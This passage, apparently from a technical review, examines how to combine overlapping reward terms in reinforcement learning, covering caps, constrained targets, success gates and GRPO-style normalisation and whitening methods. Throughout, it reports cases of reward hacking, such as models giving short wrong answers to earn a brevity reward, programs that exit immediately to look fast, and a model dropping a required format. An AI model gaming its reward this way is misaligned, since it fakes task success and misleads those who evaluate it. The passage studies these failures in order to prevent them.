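Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to how people chose reward values. About 83 per cent of participants ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a matching value. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Designers who judge each reward separately would presumably also overlook double counting, although the study didn't test this. It used one toy problem with a single table of rewards, and some participants qualified as experts by having passed a course.

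The study also shows why an ablation is a guide only to the settings in which it was run. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards under several settings and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task during training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a Kendall correlation of 0.07, so, ties aside, they agreed on which of two rewards was better only about 54 per cent of the time. If removing a term helps at one discount factor, it may well hurt at another.

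Participants also tended to fit their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. But a reward counted as better if it added an average of only four steps without hunger per episode, so some of these differences were small.

### Choosing terms by a minimum-cost cover

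A designer could select reward terms systematically instead of pruning them by trial and error. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose doing this with a graph of causes and effects. The designer lists measurable outcomes, draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, and gives every outcome a cost, which can reflect how hard the outcome is to measure or how poor a measure it is. The designer also marks the outcomes that the reward must account for.

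An outcome is *covered* if it is one of the chosen reward terms, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The method finds the lowest-cost set of terms that covers every marked outcome. Here is a small example with invented costs.

| Outcome | Causes | Cost | Must be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | None listed | 1 | No |
| Collisions | None listed | 2 | No |
| Passenger discomfort | Hard braking | 5 | Yes |
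| Repair bill | Hard braking, collisions | 3 | Yes |
| Injuries | Collisions | 4 | Yes |

Using the three marked outcomes as reward terms would cost 12 and count each collision twice. Using hard braking and collisions instead costs 3 and covers everything. Each collision then counts in one term, whose weight has to reflect both repairs and injuries.

With many outcomes, there are too many combinations to check by hand. Shi and Knox prove that a set of terms is a cover exactly when it blocks every path of arrows from a root cause to a marked outcome. The task can therefore be treated as a standard problem about pipes, where each outcome is a pipe whose capacity is its cost. The goal is to stop all flow from the root causes to the marked outcomes by cutting the pipes with the lowest total capacity. An algorithm solves this exactly and quickly, even for large graphs.

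The minimum-cost cover can still contain overlapping terms, because the algorithm minimises cost and doesn't measure overlap. If collisions cost 8 to measure instead of 2, the minimum-cost cover is hard braking, the repair bill and injuries, also at a total cost of 8. The agent is then penalised for hard braking directly and again through the repair bill.

The framework's final step may correct for any remaining double counting, because it fits the weights to a person's comparisons of whole trips. The person chooses between pairs of invented trips, and each choice narrows the range of possible weights. But the method assumes that the choices are consistent and that a weighted sum can express them, so one careless choice could rule out the right weights.

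More seriously, the method often replaces a term for an outcome with a term for its cause. A penalty for hard braking, for example, discourages the emergency stops that prevent collisions. Knox and colleagues would call this penalty a shaping reward, and they advise designers to measure what they want achieved instead of how to achieve it. The designer can weight the algorithm against poor substitutes, but must then make the judgement that the algorithm was meant to replace.

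Shi and Knox also recommend using several different proxies when an agent might game one of them. This conflicts with their advice to remove redundant terms, and their framework includes no rule for choosing between the two. The framework is supported by mathematical proofs, but nobody has yet reported training an agent on a reward chosen this way, so we don't know whether such a reward produces better behaviour.

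### Caps

When a term is useful up to a point, the designer can keep it and limit how much reward it gives. A simple cap stops giving reward for a term once its total for the episode reaches a fixed amount. For example, rewarding the corridor agent only for its first key pick-up caps that term at 0.2.

Separate caps are less effective when reward terms overlap, because the agent can reach every cap with the same behaviour. In the coin loop, the coin term and the score term each add 0.2 per lap. If the designer caps each term at 1, the best policy is to walk five laps and then finish, for a return of 6.72 compared with 6.05 for finishing at once. If a single cap of 1 applies to their sum, the best policy is to walk two laps and then finish. The agent finishes in both cases, which it never did without a cap, but it finishes three laps sooner when the cap applies to the sum.

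Designers need to know where a reward term stops being useful to cap it sensibly. Pleines and colleagues had to judge this themselves when they limited the level reward in Pokémon Red.

### Holding each score at a target

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tried to find such limits by experiment in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward term was METEOR, a score for how closely the line's wording matches what the person said. The other was 1 if the line had the same intent as the original, such as asking a question or giving information.

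To judge quality, the researchers averaged six other automatic measures, three of similarity to the original text and three of variety. They first trained models on each of the two reward terms alone, and both times quality rose with the score for a while and then fell. They call the score at which quality peaks the *proxy point*.

Correlation between terms makes proxy points hard to find one at a time. Suppose two scores x and y determine quality as

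quality = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

so that the best value of each is 1. The designer trains on x alone and looks for the peak. If y doesn't move, quality peaks at x = 1, as it should. But if y rises half as fast as x, so that y = 0.5x, the peak appears at x = 1.2. If y rises twice as fast as x, it appears at 0.6. The designer would then set the wrong limit for x, because part of the change in quality came from y.

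Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores and found its highest point, at about 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These values differed from the peaks found for each score separately, and using them as targets gave better results. They attribute the difference to correlation, but they never varied the correlation to test this. The best level of one score might depend on the other even if the two were uncorrelated, and an error in the fitted surface could also shift its peak.

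To hold the scores at their targets, they replaced the fixed weights with learned ones, called *Lagrange multipliers*. The main objective is now to stay close to the original model. A term's multiplier rises while its score is below target and falls while it is above. With two terms, the advantage used for each update is

A = (2 − f₁ − f₂)A₀ + f₁A₁ + f₂A₂

where A₀ is the advantage for staying close to the original model, A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the two scores, and f₁ and f₂ are the multipliers, squeezed to lie between −1 and 1. If intent is below target with f₁ = 0.6 and METEOR is above target with f₂ = −0.2, the weights are 1.6, 0.6 and −0.2. The model now loses reward for raising its METEOR score further.

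Using targets should make double counting less of a problem. In a plain sum, a duplicated term makes the behaviour it rewards more valuable for as long as training lasts, whereas with targets both copies stop adding reward once the score is high enough. But correlation limits which targets the model can reach together. The researchers had to start their automatic search near the original model's scores because it otherwise proposed impossible pairs, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score.

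Across five seeds, two versions of the method reached higher final quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had tuned those weights over ten runs. Setting the targets 10 per cent too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10 per cent too high made quality worse. The method also held up better than PPO when training lasted three times as long.

The method's weakness is that it needs a quality measure during training. Moskovitz and colleagues used the same measure to choose the targets and to evaluate the results. They picked it because it could show overoptimization of both rewards, not because it matched human opinion. They also tested only two reward terms.

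Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on correctness plus a secondary reward such as brevity. In nearly every setting, existing ways of combining rewards, including constraints, made the models less accurate. A constraint usually applies to an average score, and a model can meet a brevity target by giving short wrong answers.

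### Paying secondary terms only on success

A gate prevents this by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct. Li and colleagues model the choice between two strategies, with correctness and brevity each worth a reward of 1. One strategy is to write a short answer, which always earns the ungated brevity reward but is correct only 10 per cent of the time. The other is to work through the problem, which gives a correct answer 91 per cent of the time and one that is both correct and short 10 per cent of the time.

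| Strategy | Correct | Short | Plain sum | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short answer | 10% | 100% | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Work through the problem | 91% | 10% | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The plain sum of the reward terms gives short answers a higher reward than working through problems, even though the short answers are nearly always wrong. The gate removes most of the reward for short answers and leaves the reward for working through problems unchanged. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO, if it follows its average update exactly, ends up always choosing short answers under the plain sum, even if it starts out preferring to work through problems. With the gate, it ends up always working through problems, even if it starts out preferring short answers.

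Lowering the weight on brevity can also work, but the safe weight depends on how good the model is. On a problem with no correct short answer, a short answer earns only the brevity weight, while working through the problem earns an average reward equal to the model's success rate. A weight of 0.5 is therefore safe for a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time but not for one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a weight safe at one model size failed at another.

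In tests, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on the plain sum solved 22 per cent of problems in at least one of four attempts. With the gate, it solved 58 per cent, and its answers were 44 per cent shorter than those of a model trained only to be correct. One smaller model trained on the plain sum answered a question about remainders with only "1", which was wrong. Models rewarded for fast programs wrote programs that exited immediately.

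These exploits can occur even when the reward terms don't overlap. An agent can earn a brevity reward with a bare guess, even if the guess is wrong. Gating adds a dependence between the terms, so that the agent can earn the secondary reward only by succeeding.

Verma's search agent had the same problem with its five-term sum. Its correctness term was F1, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8 per cent of test questions. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, and about 88 per cent of its answers counted as supported by the text it had retrieved. But exact matches had fallen to 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed around step 1,302, with answers reaching the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

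Verma then changed the formula to

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (secondary terms)

where σ is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. If the secondary terms add up to 0.5, the two formulas pay as follows.

| F1 | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.37 |

A wrong answer now earns no reward for looking well researched. Because the gate scales with correctness, a partly correct answer still earns some reward for good searching, whereas a yes-or-no gate would give it none.

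The gate also switches off penalties when the answer is wrong, so the agent no longer loses anything by searching twenty times. If the penalties exceeded about 1.37, a correct answer would earn less than a wrong one. A designer could leave the penalties outside the gate, but an agent that rarely succeeds might then learn to avoid them by not searching.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the agent from earning reward by getting worse, but the evidence is fairly weak. Two later evaluations of one version of the agent, both on 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. Verma could not explain this 7.7-point gap, which is larger than the fall from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. In a later ablation without the gate, training also did not collapse, although the results were worse. The plain sum therefore explains the decline in accuracy better than it explains the collapse.

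*OpenReward* (2025) gives some independent support. It describes a model trained to judge long answers with search tools and rewarded for tool use only when its final judgement was correct. Rewarding tool use regardless of correctness made the model search too much, while rewarding only correct judgements made it search too little.

A gate that opens on success doesn't require the agent to succeed quickly, so the agent can still collect extra shaping rewards first. Suppose the corridor agent has 200 steps and receives all its key rewards when it opens the door. With γ = 0.999, going straight to the door is worth 10.0, and picking up the key ninety times first is worth 23.0. The gate prevents the agent from collecting key rewards without ever opening the door, but this designer still needs a cap. Gated terms that overlap also reward the same behavior twice once the gate is open.

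### What a gate costs

The designer rewarded the corridor agent for the key because the agent so rarely reached the door by chance. If the designer gates that reward on opening the door, the agent gets nothing for the key until it has already solved the task. Gating a shaping reward in this way withholds it when the agent most needs it.

GRPO trains a language model by comparing its answers to the same question. If the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time and writes eight answers per question, all eight fail for about 92 per cent of questions. A strict gate then gives all eight the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Without the gate, the secondary terms would still give better failures a higher reward than worse ones. Verma recommends using a gate only when the model already succeeds reasonably often, and otherwise starting with worked examples,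 partial credit or easier tasks.

A designer can also gate each stage on the one before it instead of on final success. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) does this for a spacecraft catching a tumbling object. The agent earns reward for tracking the object with its arms only once it has come close, for contact only if its arms are tracking the object, and for stopping the tumbling only if the contact is well centred. This guides the agent from the start and prevents it from skipping ahead. In the corridor, the designer could reward steps towards the door only while the agent holds the key, but would still have to stop it from walking back and forth.

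Gates also create correlation. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, and two secondary terms each pay 1 with probability q, independently of success and of each other. Without a gate their correlation is 0. With a gate, both pay 0 whenever the agent fails, and their correlation becomes

ρ = (1 − p)q / (1 − pq)

Suppose two reward terms are gated on success, the agent succeeds with probability p, and a successful agent earns each term independently with probability q. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the correlation between the terms is 0.44, and each term's correlation with success is 0.67. If the terms are easier to earn, with q = 0.9, the correlation between them rises to 0.88. This correlation falls as the agent succeeds more often, to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5.

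Verma found that training on F1 alone collapsed, while training with the full gated reward kept going, and suggests that different terms rarely stop providing a signal at the same time. Terms that mostly repeat correctness would lose this benefit because they would stop together. The gated reward still outlasted F1, perhaps because partial credit kept the gate slightly open for most answers.

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a language model trained on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Each task had a main reward and a gated reward for keeping answers short, and writing also had a gated score from a reward model. A failed answer could earn no more from a gated term than from the main reward. Over the first 20 training steps, the length reward correlated with the main reward at 0.75 or more on every task except writing, so at first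 it mostly repeated what the main reward measured.

Later in training, the gated secondary terms alone can determine which answers the model learns from. This happens when every answer to a question is fully correct, because they all earn the same main reward. By the last 20 steps, every answer was fully correct in 16 per cent of the groups of mathematics answers used for training. The gate doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only answers that fail. Leng and colleagues correct for it by adjusting the gated scores before adding them up.

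Dropping the gated terms altogether raised the model's score by 7.9 points in mathematics, where the length reward had been ranking answers that were all correct, and lowered it by 5.3 points in writing.

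## Normalising and decorrelating reward terms

A designer can also keep overlapping reward terms and change how the training software combines them. The most direct recent work on correlated reward terms takes this approach and comes from language model training, where developers often reward correctness, format and length at once. Nearly all of this work modifies GRPO, a method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

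### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

PPO normally trains a second network to estimate how much reward the policy earns on average. GRPO takes that average from a group of answers instead. The model writes several answers to one prompt, often 4, 8 or 16, and the software adds up the weighted terms for each. If an answer's total is R, its advantage is

A = (R − R̄) / s

where R̄ is the mean of the totals in the group and s is their standard deviation. Suppose four answers have totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. Every token in an answer (a word or part of a word) gets the same advantage.

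Because of the division by s, multiplying the whole reward by ten changes nothing. A reward made up of one term and its exact duplicate therefore trains the model just as the single term would. Double counting does harm only when there is a third term, because the duplicated term then has twice the weight it should have relative to the third.

### GDPO: normalising each term first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that GRPO discards information when it adds the reward terms before normalising. With two answers to a prompt and two yes-or-no terms worth 1 each, each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO produces the same pair of advantages whether the totals differ by 1 or 2.

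| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

In the last row, one answer earns both terms and the other earns neither. Liu and colleagues think this should produce a stronger update than a difference of one term. Their method, published in January 2026, subtracts the group mean and divides by the group standard deviation separately for each term, and only then adds the weighted results. A final division across the whole batch of prompts keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds terms. (The table leaves out this last step.)

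They also say that GDPO can separate answers in a group where every total reward is the same. In their example, two answers earn only the first term and a third earns only the second. With equal weights, however, the two normalised terms cancel exactly, so GDPO gives all three answers an advantage of 0, as GRPO does.

Dropping the division by s would also give the rows of the table different advantages, ±0.5 for a difference of one term and ±1 for a difference of two. When Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calls, the model never learned the required format.

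GDPO did better than GRPO on the same task. Over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and its format was correct 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. With a model twice as large, accuracy was 1.7 points higher under GDPO than under GRPO.

In mathematics, one term rewarded a correct answer and the other rewarded an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. The smallest model solved 29.4 per cent of problems from AIME, an American school competition, after GDPO training and 23.1 per cent after GRPO, compared with 29.8 per cent before training. GDPO cut the share of overlong answers from 91.5 to 6.5 per cent with almost no change in accuracy. The differences between the two methods were smaller with larger models, and GRPO was slightly ahead on some tests.

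Another group's comparison was less favourable to GDPO. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times with each method. GDPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on both helpfulness and safety. In mathematics, its answers were shorter, averaging 1,392 tokens against 1,568, but less accurate, at 59.3 per cent against 60.7. GDPO had shifted the balance between accuracy and length, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much the designer cares about length.

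### An exchange rate that varies by prompt

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the case for GDPO to continuous rewards. Ye and colleagues trained models to describe images and scored each caption for accuracy, completeness and style. They prove that under GRPO, two captions in the same group with equal total scores get equal advantages, even if their individual scores differ. They report better captions when they normalise each score separately.

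A designer who adds reward terms with fixed weights treats captions with equal totals as equally good. If the weights are right, GRPO correctly gives those captions the same advantage. GDPO changes the designer's relative weights from prompt to prompt, because dividing a term by its standard deviation gives it more weight on prompts where it varies little.

Normalising a reward term can magnify trivial differences. Suppose four answers to a prompt are all correct, and a length term scores them 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. GDPO normalises these scores to −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. If two of the four answers to another prompt are correct, GDPO normalises their correctness scores to 0.87 and those of the wrong answers to −0.87. Before weighting, a 0.03 difference in length score therefore has a larger effect than the difference between a right and a wrong answer. *Whitened Advantage Summation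 Policy Optimization* suggests that GDPO may waste some of its updates on such noise.

Changing the weights may also have less effect than a designer expects. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. The length reward was so easy to earn that the model kept earning it even at half the weight. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, and with GDPO it raised one model's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent.

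### What correlation does to normalised weights

Separate normalisation removes differences in scale between terms but leaves their correlations in place. Call the normalised terms z₁, z₂ and so on, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their weighted sum be

S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K

To see how closely S follows term k, take the covariance of each part of the sum with z_k and add them up. A normalised term's covariance with itself is 1, and its covariance with another normalised term is their correlation ρ. The result is

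Cov(S, z_k) = w_k + Σ w_j ρ_jk

where the sum runs over every term j other than k. Each term therefore gets its own weight plus a share of the weight of every term that correlates with it. With two terms weighted 1 and 0.5, the covariances are:

| Correlation between the terms | Heavier term | Lighter term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the term with half the weight tracks the sum almost as closely as the heavier one.

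However, 0.8 of that 1.3 comes from the heavier term, because the two terms tend to rise together. That 0.8 would remain if the designer deleted the lighter term from the sum, so including it adds only 0.5. A high covariance shows that answers scoring well on the lighter term tend to have a higher sum. It doesn't show that the term has too much influence. If the designer chose the weights for a plain sum of raw rewards, correlation gives no reason to change them.

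*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* calculates that, for one set of tool-calling rewards, correlations between terms account for 34 per cent of the variance of the normalised sum with two terms, 49 per cent with three and 57 per cent with four. The shares are this high largely because gates on accuracy link the terms.

### CorrGRPO: changing the denominator

In September 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed a different correction, CorrGRPO. It keeps GRPO's numerator, R − R̄, and replaces the standard deviation with the square root of the sum of all the correlations between terms. The sum includes each term's correlation of 1 with itself and counts every pair twice. For two terms the advantage is

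A = (R − R̄) / √(2 + 2ρ)

The denominator is 1.41 if the terms are uncorrelated, 1.90 if their correlation is 0.8, and 2 if they are duplicates. A higher correlation therefore makes the update smaller for a given difference in total reward.

GRPO's denominator also grows with correlation, since the variance of a sum includes the covariances of its parts. Hu and colleagues object that terms with a large range dominate this denominator. In their example, two terms correlate at 0.98 but vary little, while a third, weakly correlated with them, accounts for 91 per cent of the variance. The strong correlation therefore hardly affects GRPO's update, but it affects CorrGRPO's much more.

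They trained models of four sizes on their program-writing reward. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four programming tests.

| Parameters | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7 billion | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

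CorrGRPO came first at every model size, but the reported figures don't show the spread across repeated training runs. On the 228 test problems from the same source as the training problems, it led GRPO by 2 problems for the smallest model and 19 for the largest. It also did better on complete tool calls for all three models that Hu and colleagues tried. In the test of agents under attack, a combined score for usefulness and safety rose from 60.1 to 89.6 per cent for the smallest model but fell from 80.3 to 79.6 per cent for the largest.

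These gains did not come from removing double counting. CorrGRPO divides every advantage in a group by the same positive number, so it can't change which answers training favours. Hu and colleagues prove that, at a given point in training, each group's reward-driven update points in the same direction as under GRPO and differs only in size. They present this as a strength because it preserves the designer's weights.

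For example, the delivery robot with a duplicated speed term scores 2.3 on its fast route and 2.0 on its slow route, although the slow route was better before the designer added the duplicate. If the group consists of one attempt at each route, GRPO gives the fast route an advantage of 0.71 and the slow route −0.71. Under CorrGRPO, the two speed terms correlate at 1 with each other and at −1 with safety, so the nine correlations add up to 1 and the advantages are 0.15 and −0.15. The update is smaller, but the robot still learns to take the wrong route.

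Hu and colleagues also note that duplicating a lone reward term doesn't double the advantage under CorrGRPO. This is equally true of GRPO.

CorrGRPO's gains may have come from giving some prompts more influence than others. GRPO rescales every group to the same spread, however little its answers differ. CorrGRPO doesn't, so prompts where the totals differ widely affect training more. With a single reward term, CorrGRPO's denominator is 1 and it becomes GRPO without the division. Comparing CorrGRPO with this undivided GRPO on several terms would show how much the correlations contribute, but the programming results don't include that comparison. When Hu and colleagues added their denominator to GDPO, which already puts the terms on a similar scale, the average score fell from 48.9 to 48.2.

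### Whitening the terms

Changing the balance between correlated terms requires changing the numerator. *Whitening* does this by transforming the normalised terms into uncorrelated signals with equal variance, then applying the weights to those signals. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* proposed it in May 2026, on the grounds that summing overlapping rewards can "double-count the same variation". Its method whitens only terms that occur in the same task. It estimates their correlations from a running average over batches, so it reduces correlation but does not remove it exactly.

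*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* studies a similar method, WAS-PO, and shows where it goes wrong. With two normalised terms, whitening can be thought of as rescaling their sum and their difference. If the terms correlate at 0.8, they mostly move together, so their sum has a variance of 3.6 and their difference a variance of 0.4. Whitening shrinks the sum and stretches the difference until their variances are equal, then converts them back into two signals, each as close as possible to one of the original terms.

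Suppose the designer's weights are a for the heavier term and b for the lighter one. Applying them to the whitened signals is equivalent to giving the original normalised terms these weights:

heavier term: (a + b) / 2√(1 + ρ) + (a − b) / 2√(1 − ρ)

lighter term: (a + b) / 2√(1 + ρ) − (a − b) / 2√(1 − ρ)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, both fractions equal 0.559, so the heavier term gets a weight of 1.118 and the lighter term gets exactly 0. Whitening has removed the lighter term because 1.118 units of the heavier term contain 1 unit of its own signal and 0.5 units of the lighter term's, the amounts the designer chose.

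At a higher correlation, the heavier term contains too much of the other signal, and the only way to correct this is to subtract some of the lighter term. The lighter term's weight is negative when the second fraction exceeds the first. Squaring both and rearranging gives

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

The correlation threshold is 0.80 when the two terms have weights of 1 and 0.5, 0.55 when the weights are 1 and 0.3, and 0.20 when they are 1 and 0.1. Whitening is therefore most likely to turn a term into a penalty when the designer has given it a small weight. The paper advises against whitening a safety reward unless the designer ensures that its weight can't become negative.

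With two equal weights, the second fraction is zero and whitening only rescales both terms. Whitening reduces the double counting of equally weighted duplicates only if there is a third term, and even then only partly. Suppose the delivery robot's two speed terms are duplicates, safety is uncorrelated with speed, and all three terms vary equally. Whitening multiplies each speed term by 1/√2, so together they count 1.41 times as much as safety, instead of twice as much. The fast route then scores 1.77 and the slow route 1.71, so the robot still wrongly takes the fast route. Whitening corrects too little when duplicates have equal weights and too much when their weights differ, so the designer would do better to find the duplicates and merge them.

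### A model that learned to drop its format

The reversal happened in one of the paper's experiments, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems using two reward terms. The accuracy term, with weight 1, rewarded a correct answer. The format term, with weight 0.3, rewarded a correct answer that also used a set phrase. Early in training, nearly every correct answer used the phrase, so the terms had a correlation of about 0.98, far above the 0.55 threshold at which the format weight turns negative. Whitening then gave accuracy a weight of 2.94 and format a weight of −2.01.

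At that point in training, about two thirds of answers earned each reward. Normalising the rewards and applying these weights gives the following scores, before the final rescaling:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct, with the phrase | 0.62 |
| Correct, without the phrase | 4.88 |
| Wrong | −1.40 |

A correct answer that left out the phrase scored about eight times as much as one that included it. Leaving it out carried no penalty, because the answer-checking software accepted the last number in the text if it couldn't find the phrase.

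The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500. Accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81, but GDPO reached 0.86 on both accuracy and format. The method for combining the reward terms created the incentive to drop the phrase, since neither term was faulty and their plain sum would have trained the model to satisfy both.

As the model abandoned the phrase, the real correlation dropped to about 0.41 by step 50, but WAS-PO's estimate lagged because it is a running average in which each new batch counts for 1 per cent. The estimate could hardly have fallen below the threshold before step 58. A faster average would react sooner but would be noisier, and noise makes whitening least reliable when the terms are nearly identical. With these weights, an estimate of 0.90 instead of 0.98 would change the weight on format from −2.0 to −0.6.

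### Higher training reward but no better answers

In its main experiments, the paper used the same model to write tool calls, with rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure weighted 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two-term experiments used only accuracy and format, and the three-term experiments added length. The training reward in the table is the weighted sum averaged over 500 steps, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Held-out accuracy is the score on 500 new prompts.

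| Terms | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy, GRPO | Held-out accuracy, GDPO | Held-out accuracy, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three terms, WAS-PO raised the training reward by 3.8 per cent over GDPO and was ahead in all seven pairs of runs. Its held-out accuracy was slightly lower than GDPO's with three terms, which could be chance, and 0.03 lower with four, although the four-term accuracies come from only two runs per method. GRPO, which makes no correction, did best with two terms and with four.

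The mismatch may be partly due to how the researchers collected the answers. They sampled training answers from the model's probabilities, but on the new prompts they always took the most probable next token. A method that makes the model more consistent sooner would raise the measure on training answers without raising the one on new prompts.

It's also unclear whether whitening caused the higher training reward, because WAS-PO makes a second change to GDPO. It normalises each term over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group, so an answer to an easy prompt tends to get a positive advantage even if every answer to that prompt was equally good. The researchers also trained a version with batch normalisation but no whitening. With two terms it scored 0.965, compared with 0.972 for WAS-PO on the same three seeds, a gap about as large as that between two runs with identical settings.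 This suggests that batch normalisation, not whitening, made WAS-PO worse than GDPO with two terms. They did not run this version with three or four terms, where the gains appeared.

### Keeping the terms separate

Another method avoids adding the rewards into one number per answer. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve a problem and then state how confident they were in the solution. Their method calculates one advantage from correctness and applies it only to the solution, then calculates another from the accuracy of the stated confidence and applies it only to the confidence statement. It performed about as well as a carefully designed single reward. But each reward must apply to a separate part of the text, so the method can't separate rewards for compiling and for passing tests,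 which both concern the same program.

Fang and colleagues propose ORPG, which calculates a separate gradient for each reward term. Each gradient is the change to the model's parameters that would increase that term fastest. If the two gradients conflict, ORPG removes the conflicting part. If they broadly agree, it reduces the dominance of the larger one. However, it leaves their sum unchanged when they point in exactly the same direction, as they do for duplicate terms with the same normalisation. ORPG scored higher than GRPO and GDPO on helpfulness, safety and mathematics, but in mathematics it also compared lengths only among correct answers. This restriction works like a gate, so the gradient adjustments may not explain the whole improvement.

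### Would these methods help in games?

None of these experiments involved a game. The methods could be adapted to one, since an emulator can restart an agent from the same state repeatedly to produce the group of attempts that GRPO needs. But GRPO would give every action in an attempt the same advantage, so in a Pokémon Red episode, the button press that won a battle would get the same credit as thousands that did nothing. PPO assigns credit to individual actions, but to normalise terms separately it would have to estimate the expected return of each term, much as Brys and colleagues kept separate Q-values for each signal.

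Normalising each reward term separately might help when winning is rare. If an agent wins 1 game in 100, the standard deviation of the win term across those games is about 0.1, so normalising over the batch multiplies the term's weight by ten. The weight would shrink as wins became more common. Normalisation would also magnify any shaping term that hardly varied between games, whether or not it mattered.

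Whitening would not address the exploits with the clearest evidence. The Bulbasaur agent's loop, for example, earned reward only from the healing term, so there was no second term to decorrelate from it. Healing might have correlated negatively with quest events across whole episodes. In that case, whitening would have given both terms more weight, which could have made healing more attractive.

OpenAI Five's negative weight on kills comes closest to whitening by hand, since WAS-PO also gives a negative weight to a term that others largely predict. However, the Dota 2 designers considered the total reward for a kill, whereas WAS-PO calculates weights from correlations alone and can discourage behaviour that the designer wanted. Before any training, a designer could calculate the whitened weights from recorded games and look for negative ones, which would point to terms that may overlap. The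 designer could then decide by hand how much reward each event should give.
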